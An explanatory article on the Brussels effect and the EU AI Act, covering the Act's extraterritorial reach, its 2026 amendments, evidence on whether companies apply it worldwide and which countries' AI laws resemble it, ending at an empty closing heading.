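# The Brussels effect debate over the EU AI Act

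## The Brussels effect thesis and the AI Act's reach outside the EU

The Brussels effect is the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU without an agreement that requires it. Companies elsewhere apply EU rules because doing so is profitable, or governments elsewhere adopt similar rules. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission describes it on its *AI Act* page as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere. People have argued over whether the rest of the world would follow it since the Commission proposed it in 2021.

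### Bradford's five conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), a law review article, and developed the argument in a 2020 book with the same title. She built on an older idea about California, whose market was so large and whose consumer and environmental rules were so strict that manufacturers had reason to build everything they made to the Californian standard. This seemed to be the opposite of the "race to the bottom" that critics of globalisation had long warned about, in which countries relax their rules to attract business. Bradford argues that the EU has the same effect on the whole world as California had on manufacturers. *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of the article, sets out the conditions under which this can happen.

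The Brussels effect first requires a large market. A foreign producer weighs the value of its EU customers against the cost of adapting to EU rules, so a company that sells a lot in Europe has little choice but to comply, while one that sells hardly anything there can leave the market. Bradford's example is an EU directive on scrapped cars, which covers recyclable parts and toxic heavy metals. It affected Japanese and Korean manufacturers, who had a strong presence in Europe, but had very little effect on American ones, who sold virtually no cars there.

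The second condition is regulatory capacity. The regulator needs the expertise and legal powers to enforce its rules, above all the power to shut a non-compliant firm out of the market. Third, the jurisdiction must prefer strict rules. A product that satisfies the strictest rule will usually satisfy laxer ones too, so the strictest rule is the one that spreads to other markets. Fourth, the rules must target something that cannot leave the jurisdiction. Consumers stay in Europe whatever the rules on food or toys, so a seller has to meet those rules or give up the customers. Capital can move, so an EU tax on financial transactions might push trading to financial centres elsewhere.

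The fifth and most important condition is that a company's product or conduct must be hard to divide by market, because two versions would be unlawful, technically impractical or too expensive. Bradford is explicit that the first four conditions only enable the EU to regulate firms beyond its borders. The Brussels effect begins when an exporter that has adapted to EU rules for its EU sales decides to apply them to its sales everywhere. Much of the later dispute depends on whether AI systems are hard to divide in this sense, which is an empirical question.

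Bradford uses the term "de facto Brussels effect" for cases where companies apply EU rules to products they sell outside the EU although no law there requires it. A de jure effect occurs when governments outside the EU adopt laws influenced by EU law. She argues that the de jure effect tends to follow the de facto one, because exporters that have already paid to meet the EU standard lobby for the same standard at home, so that domestic rivals that do not export must pay to meet it too. She distinguishes both effects from treaties, in which states negotiate a common rule, and from coercion by threats or sanctions. In her account, foreign firms would often prefer another rule but follow the EU's because losing the EU market would cost them more.

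In *EU AI Act*, the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf complains that people use the term "Brussels effect" loosely. He distinguishes four kinds of Brussels effect: EU law applies directly to foreign companies, foreign legislatures copy it, companies adopt it voluntarily, and international agreements and technical standards absorb it. The first fits poorly with Bradford's own account, since a foreign company that obeys EU law to sell in the EU is doing what any importer does. The distinction matters a great deal for the AI Act because the Act applies directly to so many foreign companies.

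### The GDPR as precedent

Expectations for the Act came largely from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. In 2019 Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, and Ursula von der Leyen, about to become president of the Commission, both called for a GDPR for AI. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) start from those calls in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI. They credit the GDPR with changing products in several non-EU countries and influencing foreign laws, and they forecast both effects for parts of the AI Act.

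The change in products is the de facto half of the GDPR precedent. An American company serving Americans at home generally falls outside the GDPR, so there is a de facto effect if it gives them European-style privacy rights that no American law requires. In 2014, Bradford made a similar point about the EU's earlier privacy rules, writing that EU regulation determined the privacy settings Americans adjust on Facebook.

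The legal side of the precedent is more contested. Many countries now have data protection laws that resemble the EU's, but a rival explanation is that much of the copying stems from Convention 108, a data protection treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 1981. The Council of Europe is separate from the EU and has more members, and countries outside Europe can join the convention. A country that legislates in order to join is adopting the rules by treaty, which Bradford distinguishes from the Brussels effect. Because the convention and the GDPR share much of their content, similar wording in a foreign statute does not show which text its drafters followed. Greenleaf accepts that foreign legislatures copied the GDPR on a large scale, but he does not attribute this to Bradford's market mechanism.

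The GDPR also gave other countries an incentive to copy it. If the Commission declares a country's data protection adequate, companies may send personal data there from the EU without further safeguards. The AI Act has no equivalent procedure, which is a reason to expect other countries to copy it less.

### What the Act regulates

The Act sorts AI mainly by the risk of its use. It bans the riskiest uses outright. The European Commission counts nine bans, including those on social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The next tier is high-risk systems. Some of these have uses that the Act lists as risky, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. Others are part of products already covered by EU safety law, such as the AI in a surgical robot. Siegmann and Anderljung estimate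 that 5–15% of the EU's AI market would count as high-risk under the 2021 draft.

Most high-risk duties fall on the provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system or model and puts it on the market. Deployers, who use a system professionally, have fewer duties. The Chambers legal guide *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) lists risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and conformity assessment as the main requirements. A conformity assessment checks, before sale, that the system meets all the other requirements. Providers often carry it out themselves, and among the listed uses only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor.

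Transparency duties apply more widely. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, and providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way. Providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks.

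Fines for banned practices run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Rossi reports in *EU AI Act's Next Phase Puts Pressure on Big Tech* that the ceiling for general-purpose models is €15 million or 3%. Because the percentages apply to worldwide turnover, a large American company's sales at home raise the maximum fine it faces in Europe.

### Article 2 and a recruiter in Singapore

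Article 2 of the Act sets out who must obey it, and the location of a company's headquarters matters little. For example, the Act can apply to a Singapore firm with no European office if it supplies a Dutch employer with software that ranks job applicants.

If the firm licenses the software to the employer, it has placed a system on the EU market. Article 2 covers every provider who does that, whether established in the EU or in a third country. The Dutch employer is a deployer established in the EU and has duties of its own.

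The Act can also apply if the firm keeps the software in Singapore, runs the applications through it there and emails the employer a ranked shortlist. Although no software enters the EU, Article 2 also covers providers and deployers in third countries when someone uses their system's output in the Union. The law firm Freshfields describes a nearly identical case, in which an Asian recruitment company analyses candidates with AI and sends a report to an EU customer. It concludes that the Act is likely to apply because the company intended the report for use in the EU. Without such a rule, an employer could avoid the Act by having its screening done offshore.

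The reach of the output rule is less clear. The article refers to output used in the Union, while the recital that explains it refers to output intended for use there. If the Singapore firm bought its software from, say, a Korean developer who never thought about Europe, the developer might have to comply under the article's wording but probably not under the recital's. The rule also doesn't cover some harms. *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, a legal blog post, gives the example of AI that controls the temperature of a foreign server farm on which EU users depend. A failure could hurt people in the EU, even though the system's output is used only where the servers are. The Act entirely excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

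Once the high-risk rules apply, the Singapore firm will have to manage risks, check its training data, document the system, provide for human oversight and complete the conformity assessment. It will also need an authorised representative in the EU, a requirement that William Fry's *A Practical Guide to the Extraterritorial Reach of the AI Act* stresses for non-EU companies. This is not the Brussels effect, because the firm is obeying a law that applies to it.

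Suppose the firm's next client is an employer in Jakarta, where no law imposes comparable duties. If the firm supplies the same documented and tested version, it extends EU compliance to a market that doesn't require it, which is a de facto effect. If it keeps a cheaper version for Jakarta, it is differentiating, and the Act has changed only its European business. If Indonesia later adopted a law modelled on the Act, that would be a de jure effect, whichever version the firm had been selling. Even if the firm supplies the same version in both markets, it may be responding to an EU law other than the Act. *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It* points out that EU anti-discrimination law already governs employment decisions, and that much of what the Act regulates is also processing of personal data under the GDPR.

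### Enforcement abroad

The Act can cover a firm in Singapore, but the EU may struggle to collect a fine from it. In *Towards the Effective Extraterritorial Enforcement of the AI Act*, Michal Czerniawski (2024) draws evidence from the GDPR because both laws apply according to where a company's activity takes effect. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Enforcing it against companies outside the member states has been persistently difficult, according to a summary of Czerniawski's findings in AI World's *Notable AI Research Papers* (2026). Czerniawski calls such enforcement an "elephant in the room" that the EU's legislators failed to address in the AI Act.

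He does credit them with one improvement. Under the GDPR, the national authority where a company has its main EU office usually takes the lead, while the AI Act created a central body, the Commission's AI Office, with powers over general-purpose models. But the AI Office has no more authority in Singapore than an EU country's regulator does. Amendments to the Act in 2026 gave the AI Office new powers over certain AI systems, including powers to demand information, order access to a system and impose daily penalties. Its inspectors may enter business premises only within the EU.

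If a company has subsidiaries, staff and large revenues in Europe, the EU can collect a fine there or take the product off the market. But if a small Singapore firm has only one Dutch client, the EU in practice has leverage mostly over the client. Czerniawski argues more broadly that the Brussels effect can complement enforceable law but cannot replace it. Bradford's condition of regulatory capacity supports his argument, because a firm that can safely ignore the rules on its EU sales has no compliant version to offer anyone else.

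### What applies in December 2026

The Act's duties start on different dates, and in 2026 the EU moved some of the most important dates. In May negotiators provisionally agreed a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The EU adopted them as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 8 July and published in the Official Journal on 24 July. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. Several articles from mid-2026 still give the outdated August 2026 start date for those rules.

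| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Eight original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026; for the marking of AI output, 2 December 2026 if the system was on the market before August |
| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
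| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk systems in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

The recitals of the amending regulation cite delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities, which together threatened to make compliance much more expensive. The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component, moved machinery largely out of the Act and into its own sectoral law, and softened the duty on companies to ensure that staff understand AI. But they expanded the Act by banning sexual deepfake systems. The ban covers systems made for that purpose and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material and lack reasonable safeguards.

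An exemption for existing systems may matter as much as the delay. The high-risk rules will not apply to a system already on the EU market before the new dates unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Under the EU's recitals, one unit lawfully on the market before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. If the Singapore firm sells its screening software to the Dutch employer in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged, it may never have to meet the high-risk requirements for that product. Software rarely stays unchanged for long, so the firm will probably lose the exemption eventually, but it will have some control over when.

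The 2022 forecast of a de facto effect centred on high-risk systems, but as of December 2026 no company has to meet the Act's requirements for them yet. A firm that already builds its hiring software to that standard, whether for customers inside or outside the EU, is doing so before the requirements apply. For now, evidence of how companies behave under duties already in force must come from the bans, the transparency rules and the rules for general-purpose models.

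## Whether companies apply the Act's rules worldwide

When the EU introduces a stricter rule, a company must decide whether to stay in the EU market and, if it stays, whether to sell the EU-compliant version of its product elsewhere too. Siegmann and Anderljung based their 2022 forecast on these two decisions.

Much of the cost of staying in the EU market is the same however little a company sells there. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate of €193,000–330,000 for setting up a quality management system, which the Act requires for high-risk systems, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. A vendor with hundreds of European customers can spread that cost across them, but the Singapore recruitment firm with a single Dutch client might well drop the client.

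### One version or two

A company that stays in the EU market has already paid the fixed cost of EU compliance, so it only needs to compare its possible profits outside the EU. If it sells the compliant version there, it earns that version's revenue minus the variable cost of compliance, which grows with sales and includes, for example, staff to oversee the system's decisions. If it sells a separate version, it earns that version's revenue minus its variable compliance cost, the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules, and the cost of keeping two versions. Siegmann and Anderljung make the simplifying assumption that a product that meets EU rules also meets every other country's rules.

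These invented figures show the comparison for a company that sells hiring software.

| Outside the EU, € million (invented) | EU version everywhere | Separate version |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 394 | 400 |
| Variable compliance cost | −6 | −1 |
| Fixed cost of other countries' rules | 0 | −2 |
| Cost of keeping two versions | 0 | −12 |
| Result | 388 | 385 |

In this example, the company sells the EU version everywhere. That version brings in less and costs more to run, but maintaining a second version would cost €12 million. If that cost were only €2 million, the right-hand column would come to €395 million and the company would sell two versions. The two options are equally profitable when the cost is €9 million. Customer demand also affects the choice. If the compliant version brought in €390 million instead of €394 million, the company would sell two versions even at the €12 million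 cost. Compliance can also raise revenue, because some buyers treat it as a sign of quality. Buyers in Australia and New Zealand see the EU's CE mark this way, according to Siegmann and Anderljung.

The cost of keeping two versions of an AI system depends largely on how early in development they have to split. Developers design the system, collect data, train a model, often fine-tune it (train it further for a particular use) and then build an interface. If EU rules on representative data force a company to collect new data and retrain, keeping a separate version for other markets requires a second training run, and each version learns from fewer users. This early fork favours a single version. A rule that chatbots must identify themselves allows a late fork, since the company can show a notice only to visitors with European IP addresses. Tesla made a late fork when the EU revised its driver-assistance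 rules in 2018, limiting Autopilot in Europe through a software update and leaving cars elsewhere unchanged.

It is often hard to predict at what point in development a company would split its product into EU and non-EU versions. A developer may be able to meet a rule on bias by fine-tuning a finished model or filtering its output, which is much cheaper than retraining. The data rules could even work against a de facto Brussels effect. Under the 2021 draft, training data had to reflect the geographical setting in which people would use the system. On a strict reading, companies would have to train systems for Europe on European data, and they might not want to sell those systems elsewhere.

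A company can also apply some requirements worldwide and others only in the EU. Once it has written technical documentation for the EU, giving it to customers elsewhere costs almost nothing. Human oversight may be more like content moderation, for which Facebook reportedly employed between 15,000 and 35,000 people in 2021. The number of moderators grows almost in proportion to the number of users. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore thought a de facto effect was more likely for documentation, record-keeping, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity than for the high-risk rules as a whole.

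### The 2022 forecasts

The report's inputs were rough even at the time. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more. Spending data for 2021 suggested about 20% for Europe as a whole, the Commission had assumed 22% based on the EU's share of the software market, and the EU's share of world GDP was 15%. With only 5–15% of the EU market counted as high-risk, the high-risk rules would directly govern about 1–3% of the world market. Most of their global influence would therefore depend on companies choosing to follow them elsewhere.

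They used the Commission's estimate that compliance would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system. The Commission called this a theoretical maximum because it assumed companies did not yet meet any of the requirements. A study the Commission had ordered gave estimates as high as 17%.

Alex Engler's *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (Brookings, 2022) gave a more sceptical forecast overall, though the two analyses agree on a good deal.

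| Type of system | Siegmann and Anderljung | Engler |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices and other products under EU safety law | Likely | Strong, but foreign companies and standards bodies will help shape the rules |
| Hiring and worker management | Plausible, and likelier on international platforms | Strong on connected platforms, weak for locally built systems |
| Credit scoring | Unlikely, because markets are regional | Weak unless built into an international platform |
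| Policing, border control and other government uses | Unlikely | At most an inspiration to other countries |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some, especially if compliance affects training | No forecast |
| Chatbot notices | Possible, if customers value disclosure | Likely on most websites, less so in apps |
| Banned uses | Unlikely | Mostly confined to the EU |

Medical devices are the clearest case for selling a single version worldwide. Manufacturers tend to make one device for all markets, and having to repeat their safety studies for a second version would be very expensive. Engler makes the same argument about manufacturing in general, where every variation needs its own production line and tests.

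His main contribution is the distinction between platforms and local software. LinkedIn's algorithms for placing job advertisements and recommending candidates learn from one worldwide network of users, so a European model is hard to separate from the rest. LinkedIn would probably change the whole system, and its owner, Microsoft, would then lobby against foreign laws that conflicted with the Act. By contrast, a contractor that builds CV-screening models for a multinational already makes different ones for different jobs and languages. It could keep performance logs for all of them, since logging is cheap once it has the software, but pay for careful data cleaning and human oversight only in Europe.

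The two forecasts disagree about whether companies will show chatbot notices outside the EU. Engler argues that a notice is so easy to add that no company would build a separate chatbot to avoid it. Siegmann and Anderljung answer, in effect, that hiding the notice from non-Europeans is just as easy. Under the model, both options cost close to nothing, so the outcome depends on whether customers like or dislike the notice. One could check by opening the same website from Paris and from Chicago, but the duty has applied only since August 2026, and a notice in Chicago might be due to the bot disclosure law California passed in 2018.

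Most of the other forecasts concern high-risk systems, so nobody can test them until the rules for those systems start to apply. Both forecasts also included an effect on machinery, which has since been largely removed from the Act.

### What companies write about the Act

Meanwhile, researchers have examined company documents. For *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), the Thomson Reuters Foundation's AI Company Data Initiative collected data on 2,973 companies worldwide, according to Hajdari in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. It found that 13% had an AI governance framework. Of the companies with a framework, 53% cited the Act, and 47% of those citing it had their headquarters outside the EU. The foundation describes this as a Brussels effect that is visible but not yet broad.

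The percentages imply that about 205 companies cite the Act and about 96 of those are based outside the EU. That is 3% of the sample. American companies make up 35% of the non-EU group, or roughly 34 firms, and more than half of those are in information technology.

A foreign headquarters does not exempt a company from the Act, although Hajdari says that the non-EU companies have no legal obligation to follow it. Many of the North American firms are technology and healthcare companies with a large EU business. Some of the 96 companies may have no European business, but the published percentages do not separate them out.

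A citation is also weak evidence of what a company does outside Europe. A global policy may mention the Act only because the company's European subsidiary has to follow it. Researchers had a better measure for the GDPR because they could count the rights that websites gave people outside the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding that 58% of popular websites offered American users both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere. The closest figures in the foundation's data are lower. Only 12.4% of companies worldwide require a human to review individual AI decisions. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four check whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

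*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same data. It argues that global companies may adopt the Act as their benchmark because separate AI governance systems for each market could prove too complex and legally risky. This is plausible for internal procedures, which are mostly a fixed cost. But the article also notes that some American companies responded to earlier EU platform rules by redesigning only their European services.

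Privacy policies also offer limited evidence of the Act's influence. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers 11 providers in five countries. It classifies 3,463 edits between 74 past versions of their policies, up to August 2025. Product launches and regulatory action drove most of the changes. Providers sometimes replaced the name of a specific law with a broader phrase, so a policy that doesn't name the Act may still reflect it. Naming the Act also doesn't show that a company changed anything. The study found documents that differ by jurisdiction, such as a separate OpenAI privacy policy for Europe, but legal texts are among the easiest things for a company to vary by region.

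### The Code of Practice

The rules for general-purpose models offer a better test, because they already apply and companies have made public commitments under them. The EU published its voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. About 26 companies had signed when the rules took effect that August, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

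Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and, as TechInformed reported, criticised the rest as overreach. Meta refused to sign any of it and said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". No Chinese developer of a leading model, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, is on the list. Companies that do not sign are still bound by the Act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, must demonstrate compliance by other means.

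The safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models, and its duties apply to the model itself. They apply legally only if the provider places the model on the EU market, but they are very hard to confine to Europe if the company sells the same model everywhere. Testing the model for dangerous capabilities and protecting its weights (the numbers that training produces) against theft affect every customer. Avoiding this would require training a separate version for the rest of the world, at enormous cost. A company could still vary the filters around the model by region.

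So an American customer of OpenAI or Anthropic probably gets a model that the company has assessed under the Code. It is less certain how much of this is due to the EU. In July 2026, OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). But both OpenAI and Anthropic had published safety frameworks in 2023, before the EU adopted the Act, and some US states now also have laws on frontier models. If the Code is close to what a company already does, signing it changes little about the company's practices, in Europe or elsewhere.

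The public summary of training data is easier to attribute to the EU. The Act requires it, and once it is online anyone in the world can read it, so the requirement has effect worldwide without the company deciding to extend it. But compliance has been patchy. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, published in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin assessed 39 summaries and judged that another 20 were missing. It could find only one from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that providers were delaying before enforcement began, each waiting for another to publish the first fully compliant summary.

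Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand access to models and restrict their availability on the market (Borak, 2026, *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*). In November, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Products delayed, withheld or altered for the EU

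If companies often kept products out of the EU or made special versions for it, that would count against a de facto effect. The fullest evidence is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study by GovAI, which also published the 2022 forecast. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest EU rate, at about 26%.

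GovAI's researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases in the dataset mainly to regulation. The main cause was data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data, and products that handle images, audio or live video had more trouble than text products. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the delays or non-releases. But Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, lists the AI Act among the reasons companies most often give, along with data protection and the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large platforms.

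Individual cases are also hard to link to the Act. In 2024, Meta suspended the European launch of its multimodal Llama 3 models, which ActuIA attributes to the combination of the Digital Markets Act, the GDPR and the AI Act. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models did not apply until a year later, so they could have influenced Meta only if it was anticipating them. Italy restricted ChatGPT in 2023 under the GDPR. The Italian data protection authority later fined OpenAI €15 million, but a Rome court overturned the fine in early 2026 on procedural grounds. Tesla's European version of Autopilot was a response to vehicle rules.

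A company can treat the EU differently without building a separate model for it, by delaying only one way of using the model. Anthropic's web app for Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days after the United States, while developers in both places got access to the model through its programming interface at the same time.

Delays have become rarer. GovAI found no publicly released model that the four companies had delayed or withheld in the EU in the first five months of 2026. But the Act's general-purpose rules had applied for only ten months when the data ended, and the AI Office could not yet enforce them. Figueiredo (2026) reports that the researchers think enforcement might create its own barriers. For now, they think American national security policy may be the larger obstacle for Europeans, after US export controls led Anthropic to pull its Fable and Mythos models.

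## Which countries have copied the Act and which have not

A company that extends EU rules to its other markets binds only itself and can change its mind, but a government that writes similar rules into law binds every company in its market, including those that sell nothing in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung forecast this de jure effect for parts of the Act and described four ways it could happen.

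### Four routes to a foreign law

A government may use the EU text as a model because it seems to solve a problem the government also has. Siegmann and Anderljung expected this route to matter most. It works best if the EU legislates first, other countries already worry about the same harms, and the EU promotes its approach abroad. They distinguish "learning", where a government copies a rule after seeing it succeed, from "imitation", where it copies the rule before there are any results.

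EU ideas also spread through international bodies. If the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) bases a technical standard on EU requirements, countries that use the standard adopt those requirements too. The EU has long had influence at the ISO, but by 2022 the United States and China had begun to treat AI standards as a matter of national security and to compete over them. Bradford's definition of the Brussels effect excludes cases where EU ideas spread through a binding treaty.

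EU rules can also spread when companies that already follow them lobby other governments to adopt similar ones, as Bradford described. Siegmann and Anderljung found only one clear case of this, an EU environmental management scheme that companies and green groups helped turn into an ISO standard in 1996. The heads of Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft called for an American privacy law after the GDPR, but it is hard to tell whether they seriously lobbied for one. There is little evidence that companies apply the AI Act worldwide, so few seem to have this reason to lobby for similar laws elsewhere.

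The EU can also offer easier trade to countries that adopt similar rules, as it did when Japan strengthened its privacy law and received an adequacy decision, but the AI Act includes no such incentive.

### Copying or parallel invention

Countries dealing with the same chatbots and hiring software may write similar rules independently. A de jure Brussels effect requires the EU to have influenced a country's rules, so similarity alone doesn't establish one.

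A good test of whether a law copies the EU's is to look for features that only the EU text had. Siegmann and Anderljung describe how Greenleaf did this for privacy law in 2012. Ten elements of the EU's 1995 data protection directive were missing from the older OECD and Council of Europe texts. Of 33 non-European privacy laws, 19 contained at least seven of the ten and 13 contained at least nine, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

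Some of the AI Act's most familiar parts are poor evidence that a country copied it. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) points out that the Act's definition of an AI system draws on one from the OECD, so a country that uses similar wording may have taken it from there. California required bots to identify themselves before the EU did. Any country listing worrying uses of AI would probably include hiring and lending. The Act's particular set of bans, its conformity assessment, and its separate rules for general-purpose models are better markers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces the legal category of general-purpose models to the Act.

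A law's date is a limited guide to whether it copied the Act. The Commission published its proposal three years before the Act became law, so a foreign law from 2023 could still be a copy. Drafters' statements can also mislead. The lawmaker in charge of an earlier Brazilian bill called the EU's efforts its main inspiration, yet the bill left AI to existing sectoral regulators and looked little like the Act.

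### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. It is the most substantial AI statute in a large democracy outside the EU, and people often describe it as following the European model. The table compares it with the EU Act, the Senate-approved version of Brazil's bill 2338/2023, and a Canadian bill that never passed.

| | EU AI Act | South Korea | Brazil (bill) | Canada (lapsed bill) |
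|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Banned, high-risk, transparency duties only, and the rest | "High-impact" systems and the rest | Excessive, high and lower risk | "High-impact" systems and the rest |
| Bans | Nine | None | Yes, for excessive risk | No list of banned uses |
| Checks before sale | Conformity assessment, usually by the provider | Risk review; outside certification optional | Impact assessment for high-risk systems | Company's own risk assessment |
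| General-purpose models | Duties for all, more for the most powerful | Extra duties for the most powerful | Duties on providers | Proposed in later amendments |
| Maximum fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | ₩30 million (about €21,000) | R$50 million per violation or 2% of Brazilian turnover | C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue |
| Status | In force; most high-risk rules from December 2027 | In force since January 2026 | Lower house postponed its vote in July 2026 | Lapsed in January 2025 |

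Korea's list of high-impact uses overlaps with the EU's high-risk list and includes hiring and loan decisions. If the Singapore recruitment firm sold its screening software in Seoul, it would have to manage risks, provide human oversight and tell people that it uses AI, much as it would in Europe.

But Korea enforces these duties much more lightly than the EU does. Anda Bologa, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, notes that a developer of a high-impact system files a risk review with the science ministry, and that outside certification is optional. Officials mostly step in once the system is on the market. They can order changes or impose a fine, but the highest fine is less than €22,000, compared with €35 million in the EU. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

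Korea requires no third-party audit, which Bologa emphasizes, but most EU providers of high-risk systems in the listed uses will also assess themselves. The larger difference is that an EU provider must finish the assessment and its technical file before it may sell the system.

Korea comes closest to the EU on powerful models. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions and found that only these two decide which models to cover partly by the computing power used to train them. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which brings stricter duties, though the provider can contest this. Korea's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26, and the model must also be state of the art and meet a test of severity. California's 2025 law on frontier models also uses 10^26, so Korea may have borrowed from more than one place or reached the figure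 itself.

The Basic Act also has no system for reporting serious incidents. The closest thing is a set of voluntary guidelines that the financial supervisor wrote for financial firms. The EU plausibly influenced how Korea's law classifies AI, but had little influence on the consequences for companies that ignore it.

### Brazil, Canada and Chile

Brazil's bill is closer to the original. It has a banned tier, and Almada describes it as inspired by the Act and intended to strengthen the protection of fundamental rights. The Senate approved it in December 2024, after industry had weakened some of the high-risk provisions, and it has been stalled in the lower house since. In June 2026 the house's president said that the text was still being drafted and depended on talks with the Senate (Lins 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). A month later the vote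 was postponed until after the October elections (Startupi 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*).

Brazil's judicial bodies have been able to issue binding AI rules before a general AI law is in place. The National Council of Justice, which governs the courts, requires them to report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours. The electoral court regulates synthetic campaign material.

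Bologa names Canada and Brazil as the countries closest to the EU's model, but Canada's bill never became law. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022 as part of a larger bill, which lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Canada's 2026 AI strategy expands its safety institute instead. Schwab and colleagues interviewed an expert who did not expect a general AI law, because the government's priority is to commercialise the technology.

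Chile may have made the clearest attempt to copy the Act. Greenleaf uses it as his example of a legislature emulating the Act, and one of the Chilean experts consulted by Schwab and colleagues said the government's revised bill was closely modelled on the EU law. Academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed the bill at the public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not pushed it forward, and the experts expected it to go no further in its present form.

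### Smaller copies and deliberate alternatives

Some governments have passed AI laws. Peru did so in July 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, and added categories of prohibited and high-risk uses through regulations in 2025. Bologa counts two Peruvian laws that echo the Act and seventeen further bills, but reports that analysts doubt Peru has the oversight to enforce them.

Kazakhstan's president signed an AI law in November 2025, and Vietnam's National Assembly passed one the following month. Both took effect in early 2026 and sort AI systems into three levels of risk. Vietnam requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems. Kazakhstan bans using AI for manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people and social scoring, a list so close to the EU's that it probably wasn't drawn up independently. The two laws are better evidence that the Act influences how other countries write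 their laws than that it influences the world AI market, in which both countries are small.

Japan hasn't copied the Act. Its 2025 AI law promotes development and sets no fines for companies, and most of its detailed rules are guidance. Companies may face more pressure than this suggests. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that businesses understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and the government's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI makes suppliers meet testing requirements. A company in Tokyo may therefore do some of what the Act requires.

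Switzerland has decided against a general AI law. It plans to join the Council of Europe's AI convention and amend existing laws where necessary. According to an expert review in the study by Schwab and colleagues, Switzerland relies on the Act's extraterritorial reach, since Swiss companies that sell in the EU have to comply anyway. The Act's direct reach can thus make copying it less necessary, which complicates counting both as signs of a Brussels effect.

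Norway is taking the Act itself into domestic law. It must do so under the European Economic Area agreement, which extends the EU's single-market law to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Because Norway is obliged to adopt the Act, this is not a Brussels effect, and Norway should not appear on lists of countries that chose the EU model.

### The wider count

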